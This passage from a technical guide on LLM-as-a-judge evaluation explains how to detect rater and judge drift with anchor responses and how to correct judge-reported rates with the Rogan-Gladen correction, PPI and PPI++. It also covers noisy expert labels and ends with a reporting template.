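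Without anchors, the developer would have seen only the gap of 0.9 on the June responses and might have blamed the whole increase on the new model. The developer should subtract 0.9 from the judge's scores to match the experts' June standard, or 0.5 to keep the January standard. If the gap had grown on new responses but neither the experts' nor the judge's scores on the anchors had changed, the likely cause would be the new responses, which might, for instance, use a format that the judge misreads.

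The same experts should provide the June ratings. In the running example, where expert severity has a variance of 0.20, the averages of two different panels of four typically differ by √(2 × 0.20/4), or 0.32 points, even if nobody drifts. When an expert leaves, the replacement can score the anchors alongside the remaining experts to show how their severity compares.

The anchors also reveal other kinds of drift. A fall in the standard deviation of an expert's scores suggests that the expert is using less of the scale. If the differences between an expert's old and new scores are more scattered than in earlier repeat ratings, the expert has probably become less consistent. Noise in the January scores lowers the slope of a line fitted to predict June scores from them, so a slope below 1 isn't enough to diagnose a narrower scale. In the running example, an expert who hasn't changed at all would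 have a slope of 1.50/1.80, or 0.83.

### How many anchors are enough

The developer first subtracts each anchor's January score from its June score. If these differences have a standard deviation s, a test on n anchors has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about

2.8 × s / √n

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. Suppose that s is 0.9 for both the experts and the judge, and that their differences are independent.

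| Anchors | Shift detected with 80% power | Chance of detecting the experts' 0.4 | Chance of detecting the judge's 0.3 | Chance of detecting the gap's 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.56 | 51% | 32% | 69% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 80% | 56% | 94% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 99% | 91% | Nearly 100% |

With 20 anchors, the developer could easily find that the gap had grown without being able to tell whether the experts or the judge had drifted. A result of "no significant drift" would also mean little, since the 95% interval would extend about 0.4 points on either side of the estimate.

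Having several experts score each anchor reduces s. In the running example, the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of 0.77 for one expert and 0.39 for the average of four experts. Twenty anchors would then be enough to detect a shift of 0.24 in the panel's average. For Sunkavalli's pairs of models, s ranged from 47 to 104 points, so 20 essays would be enough to detect shifts of roughly 29 to 65 points. To save the experts' time, a developer can run the judge on the full set of anchors and have the experts score a random part of it.

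Repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one, so it is reasonable to repeat a positive test on other anchors before changing anything. Each check should also compare the scores with the original ones, because a drift of 0.1 points a month is almost undetectable from one month to the next but adds up to 0.6 in half a year.

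With a long series of ratings, a statistical model can make use of the fact that drift is often gradual. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, estimates each rater's severity β in period t on the assumption that

βₜ ~ Normal(βₜ₋₁, σ)

Each rater's severity in one period is centred on its value in the period before, with a typical change of σ. Each rater has a separate σ, so a large value identifies someone whose standard keeps moving. Each severity estimate also draws on the neighbouring periods, which makes it more accurate than an estimate from one period alone. A panel of four experts who score the anchors twice a year would produce too few periods for the model to add much to a comparison of averages.

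### Experts who remember the anchors

An expert who recognises an anchor may repeat the old score from memory, which hides drift. If the experts' standard has fallen by 0.4 points but they remember and repeat their scores for a quarter of the anchors, the measured fall will be only 0.3. Experts may also take more care when they know that someone is checking them. In the Keele exam, the examiners could tell the videos from the live candidates. The markers in *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), a University of Bristol report on England's national writing tests for 14-year-olds, knew that they could lose their jobs if they did poorly on the check scripts.

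It is better to mix the anchors into ordinary work, as the school testing programme did, where about 5% of the answers raters scored were hidden checks. A developer can also prepare more anchors than a single check requires and rotate them, so each expert sees the same one only once or twice a year. Striking responses, such as one with an absurd mistake, make poor anchors because they are easy to remember.

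Even a judge that retains nothing between requests can be exposed to the anchors in other ways. A developer who puts an anchor and its score into the prompt as an example can no longer use that anchor to measure drift. Anchors on a public website may end up in the training data of a later model. Saved copies of earlier answers, like those Anand found, would also hide drift.

### Anchors that no longer resemble current responses

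AI systems improve quickly, so anchors from last year's models may all be weaker than the responses the judge now scores. A shift measured on weak responses may not apply to strong ones, because a judge's severity can vary with the quality of the response. Similarly, the Bristol report notes that its small samples of check scripts were unlikely to represent the work of all the pupils.

Replacing all the anchors at once would invalidate comparisons with earlier scores. In the school testing data, differences between answers accounted for 22% of the variation in scoring accuracy, and differences between raters for only 3%. A new set of anchors could therefore make raters look more or less accurate even if their scoring hadn't changed.

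Replacing the anchors gradually avoids this. Suppose the developer has 40 anchors and replaces 10 of them with recent responses at every check. Each check then shares 30 anchors with the previous one, and with a standard deviation of 0.9, the estimated shift has a standard error of 0.16. After four replacements, none of the original anchors remain, and the estimated total change since the beginning could have a standard error of up to 0.33. Keeping some of the original anchors permanently limits this build-up of error, while the newer ones show whether drift differs on current responses.

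### Whether the new standard is a mistake

Markers can become more accurate as they drift from their original scores. In the Bristol report, an expert panel had set a "true" mark for each check script. On the shorter writing task, new markers began 0.9 marks below the true marks on average and had become half a mark more lenient by the fifth check. Experienced markers began 0.4 below and became a quarter of a mark more lenient. Both groups therefore moved closer to the true marks. A developer who treated the first scores as correct and adjusted later ones to match would have reintroduced the earlier errors.

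Most developers don't have true marks, so they need the experts' reasons. They can show the experts the anchors whose scores changed most, with both scores but no dates, and ask which score is right and why. If the experts now fail a medical answer because a regulator has issued a warning about the drug, the old score is out of date, and the judge's instructions may need updating too. If nobody can defend the lower scores and they cluster at the end of long sessions, fatigue is the more likely cause, and the experts should rate those responses again when rested.

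The right response also depends on what the judge is meant to match. A judge that applies an examination board's standard should not change until the board changes the rules, even if the examiners have become stricter. A judge that stands in for an ordinary expert should change with the profession, even when nobody can fully justify the change. But the four experts may have changed while the rest of the profession didn't, for example because they discussed the responses with one another. Asking experts from outside the panel to rate some of the anchors can help show whether this happened, although two or three outside experts would reveal only a large difference.

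A comparison between AI systems should use the developer's chosen standard throughout. If the judge scored one system in January and another in June, the developer can rescore both sets of saved responses with the new version of the judge and apply the same adjustment to both. Otherwise, the developer could mistake the new version's extra 0.3 points for an improvement in the second system.

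## Reporting results that depend on the judge

Once a judge has passed its tests, a developer runs it on thousands of responses that no expert has read and reports a figure, such as the share that are unsafe. The judge's mistakes affect that figure, and scoring more responses doesn't remove that effect.

### How the judge's errors change a rate

Suppose 30% of a system's responses are truly unsafe. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and its true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of safe responses that it clears. If both are 90%, the judge flags 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10, or 34%, of the responses. In general, if θ is the true rate and p is the rate that the judge reports,

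p = TPR × θ + (1 − TNR) × (1 − θ)

A second system with 10% unsafe responses would have a reported rate of 18%. The judge's errors raise both rates but shrink the gap between the systems from 20 percentage points to 16, because they multiply any difference in true rates by TPR + TNR − 1, here 0.8. This factor, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts don't depend on the responses.

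Whether a judge overstates or understates a rate depends on the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 70%. This judge overstates any rate below 75% and understates any rate above it, so it could make a poor system look better and a good one look worse.

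### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation for θ gives the correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

With a reported rate of 34%, this is (0.34 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80, or 30%. The developer estimates the TPR and TNR from the calibration set, so the confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in those estimates. With n responses scored only by the judge, and m₁ unsafe and m₀ safe responses in the calibration set, the standard error is approximately

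√[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀] / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Lee and colleagues' interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, after some adjustments for small samples. The main adjustment adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each class of the calibration set, so that a judge with no observed mistakes doesn't appear infallible.

Suppose the judge scores 2,000 responses and flags 34% as unsafe. In a calibration set of 200, it flags 54 of the 60 unsafe responses and clears 126 of the 140 safe ones. After accounting for the judge's errors, the interval for the unsafe rate runs from 24% to 36%. An interval that ignored those errors would run from 32% to 36% and exclude the true rate of 30%. About four fifths of the variance comes from the calibration set, so an unlimited number of judge scores would narrow the margin only from 6.1 percentage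 points to 5.4.

In simulations with 1,000 judge-scored responses and a calibration set of 200, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did. The method also worked on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. However, the intervals for the models' win rates averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to separate systems of similar quality.

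A developer could instead have experts label 200 responses and report the experts' rate directly, which in the example gives a margin of 6.4 points. The correction improves on that only slightly, and with a weaker judge it does worse than direct labeling. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Even with unlimited judgments from the models, the correction needed fewer human labels than direct labeling for only 6 of the 56 pairs of models. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge required four times as many human labels as direct labeling. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so a judge could be right most of the time by accepting nearly all of them.

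For a release decision, adjusting the limit, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does, may be simpler than adjusting the estimate. If the limit is 10% unsafe responses, the matching limit on the example judge's reported rate is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.10, or 18%. The developer still has to allow for uncertainty in the TPR and TNR.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, doesn't need separate error rates for each class. It measures the judge's average error on the expert-labelled responses and subtracts it from the judge's average on the rest:

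corrected average = judge's average on the other responses − average of (judge − expert) on the calibration set

In the example, the judge flags 68 of the 200 calibration responses and the experts call 60 unsafe, so the judge's rate is 4 percentage points too high. Subtracting 4 points from 34% gives 30%. The same formula works for numerical scores.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

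corrected average = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the other responses − judge's average on the calibration set)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The developer chooses the λ that minimises the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. The margins below come from applying the approximate formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, to the example.

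| Method | Approximate 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 200 expert labels alone | ±6.4 |
| Rate correction | ±5.8 (±6.1 with the small-sample adjustments) |
| PPI | ±4.8 |
| PPI++ with λ = 0.68 | ±4.3 |

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the rate correction in large samples. The rate correction uses the calibration set only to estimate the judge's error rate on each class. PPI also uses the share of the set that was unsafe (30%), which is useful if the set is a random sample of the responses under evaluation.

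PPI can fail if the calibration set isn't a random sample. Suppose the developer deliberately collects 100 unsafe and 100 safe responses. The judge misses 10 of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 10 of the safe ones, so its average error is zero and PPI leaves the rate at 34%. The rate correction still gives the correct 30%. Lee and colleagues prefer the rate correction for this reason, although it needs the judge's TPR and TNR to be the same in both sets. PPI seems the better default for a developer who can choose the calibration set at random. Most versions of PPI also assume that earlier results don't influence which responses get labels, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

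The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the judge and the experts. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of expert labels that would be equally precise without a judge:

effective labels = m / [1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N)]

Here m is the number of labelled responses and N is the total. In the example, ρ² is 0.60, so 200 labels are worth about 440. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and leaving the judge out if ρ² is below 0.2. The gain can be small even at 0.4, where 30 labels among 300 responses are worth only 47.

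### High agreement doesn't make the correction unnecessary

Arawjo also shows how scores from an uncorrected judge can mislead. Six language models scored 860 of the ELLIPSE essays, which covered four topics, and their average score served as the judge. Its quadratic weighted kappa with two human raters was 0.66 on a sample of 30 essays per topic. A standard test on the judge's scores found a significant difference in quality between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human ratings of all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judge had slightly overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another, and with hundreds of essays even this small bias produced a significant result. After a PPI correction, the p-value was 0.31.

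In Arawjo's simulations with scores on an ordered scale, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a judge with little random error makes a small bias easier to detect. So a high kappa is not a reason to skip the correction.

### Sharing one calibration between two systems

A developer who has calibrated a judge on one system may want to reuse that calibration for a competing system to avoid collecting a second set of expert labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration, and the calibration shared by both models used only Qwen's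 answers.

On the biology questions, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rate correction, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rate correction, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
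| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared calibration made the judge's mistake more than twice as large. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Because the formula uses Qwen's rates, it counts the correct answers that the judge rejected from Gemma as wrong. It then divides the raw difference of −12.7 by Qwen's J of 0.38, which gives about −33. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put the two models in the wrong order, with an estimate of −21.8.

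Separate calibrations removed the false confidence, but Gemma's J was only 0.09, so the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval missed the true value. An unlucky split of the questions may explain this, since all the estimates used the same split.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, with intervals. In biology, the difference was −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13), a clear warning against using a shared calibration. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared calibration still gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points although the models were nearly tied. Developers comparing systems should therefore collect expert labels for each one, preferably on the same tasks.

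### When the expert labels contain errors

All of these methods treat the expert labels as correct. Suppose again that 30% of responses are truly unsafe and the judge is right 90% of the time in each class. This time the labels come from one expert, who is right 85% of the time in each class and whose errors are independent of the judge's.

The expert calls 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.15, or 36%, of responses unsafe. The judge and the expert both flag 24% of responses and both clear 54%. The judge's TPR therefore appears to be 24/36, or 67%, and its TNR 54/64, or 84%, although both are really 90%. The judge flags 34% of responses, and the correction gives

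(0.34 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.67 + 0.84 − 1) = 0.36

with unrounded rates. The correction has replaced the judge's rate of 34% with the expert's rate of 36%, which is further from the truth. This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. An identity in Fiedler's appendix implies that when the calibration set represents the responses under evaluation, the correction always returns the rate in the reference labels. PPI does the same: the judge's rate is 2 points below the expert's, so PPI adds 2 points.

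If the developer then applies this calibration to a system with 10% unsafe responses, the result matches neither the truth nor the expert.

| | First system | Second system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Flagged by the judge | 34% | 18% | 16 points |
| Unsafe according to the expert | 36% | 22% | 14 points |
| Corrected with the first system's calibration | 36% | 5% | 31 points |

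The judge treats both systems identically, but its apparent TPR would be 67% on the first and 41% on the second. When few responses are unsafe, a larger share of the expert's "unsafe" labels are mistakes, and the judge usually doesn't repeat them. So with noisy labels, the rate correction loses its main advantage, which is that it still works when the share of unsafe responses changes. A difference in J between two systems may also come from the expert's errors rather than the judge.

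Label errors can also affect the choice of judge. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), two judges agreed with 87.5% and 86.7% of the original labels on 240 answers. After the researchers replaced 28 labels they considered wrong, agreement rose to 95.8% and 98.3%, which put the second judge ahead. The researchers had chosen which labels to re-examine, so the new figures are not an unbiased measure of accuracy.

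### Which rate the developer wants

A hospital estimating how many answers its reviewing clinicians will block needs the expert's 36%, because those clinicians will make the same kinds of error. The 36% is also the right figure if "unsafe" means that a randomly chosen expert would call the answer unsafe. Under that definition, PPI is valid even when experts disagree, as Arawjo notes, provided that the developer chooses the labelled responses at random. If the hospital wants to know how many answers could harm a patient, it needs the 30%.

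To recover the 30%, the developer needs the expert's own error rates. Choi and colleagues apply the same correction to the human labels: (0.36 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.30. Estimating those rates requires responses whose correct labels have been established independently. With 100 unsafe and 100 safe responses, uncertainty about the expert's error rates alone would give a margin of error of nearly 8 percentage points.

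Without such responses, one label per response is not enough to determine the true rate. The 36% could come from a perfect expert and a true rate of 36%, or from an expert who is right 80% of the time and a true rate of 27%. Comparing the expert with the judge doesn't determine it either, because their verdicts provide only three independent proportions and there are five unknowns: the true rate, the expert's two error rates and the judge's two error rates.

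Adding experts helps if their errors are independent. The majority of three such experts would call 32% of responses unsafe, and the majority of five would call 31% unsafe. But *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that a majority vote may not remove the bias.

Three raters also provide seven proportions for seven unknowns, so a statistical model can estimate all seven without known answers. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) takes this approach, assuming that errors are independent once the model accounts for the true label and recorded features such as length. Using three automated judges would be cheap, but they often share errors, as *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) also found. In that study, an estimate made without known answers fell inside the comparison interval when the reference labels were adjudicated,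 but outside it when they came from one reader. Such an estimate is a useful check, but a small set of carefully established answers is better evidence.

### A reporting template

A reader needs to know what the judge was supposed to match and how uncertain the result is. The template below combines the quantities from earlier sections with items from the checklists of Fiedler and Arawjo, such as the exact judge version and how the developer chose responses for labelling. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* also recommends reporting the spread of the responses alongside any reliability figure.

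The entries continue the running example. Suppose the 100 responses were drawn at random from 2,100 that one AI system produced. The experts' average score on the 100 is 3.50, and the judge's is 3.20. On the other 2,000 responses, the judge's average is 3.30, so PPI gives 3.60. The dates and version are invented.

| Item | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Target | The average score that experts in the profession would give, for reporting a system's mean |
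| Experts | Four (A–D), treated as a random sample of the profession |
| Layout | All four rated the same 100 responses independently, then rated them again to measure inconsistency; the developer tuned the judge on other responses |
| Variance components | Responses 1.00; severity 0.20 (95% interval 0.06 to 2.9); stable disagreement 0.50; inconsistency 0.30 |
| Reliability of the four-expert mean, first occasion | 0.83 for ranking, 0.80 at face value; standard deviation of the mean scores 1.10 |
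| Ceiling on the correlation | 0.91 for a judge that knows the universe scores; 0.97 for one that reproduces this panel's settled views |
| Judge agreement | Correlation of 0.70 with the panel's mean (0.58 to 0.79), or 0.77 after correction for noise (0.66 to 0.87); with one expert left out, 0.68 for the judge and 0.66 for the expert |
| Severity gap | Judge 0.30 points below these four experts (0.15 to 0.45) |
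| Corrected result | Mean score of 3.60 by this panel's standard (3.44 to 3.76), using PPI |
| Dates and versions | First ratings 12–23 January 2026, repeats 2–13 March; judge version of 5 January, with saved prompt and settings; anchors due again in June |
| Known limits | No experts outside the panel; no independently established answers; one prompt wording; one AI system |

The interval for the corrected result applies only to these four experts' standard. The interval for the profession's standard is wider, about 2.9 to 4.3, and is the right one for reporting how good the system is in absolute terms. To compare two systems that the same four experts have rated, the developer doesn't need the wider interval and can calculate one from the difference in scores on each task.
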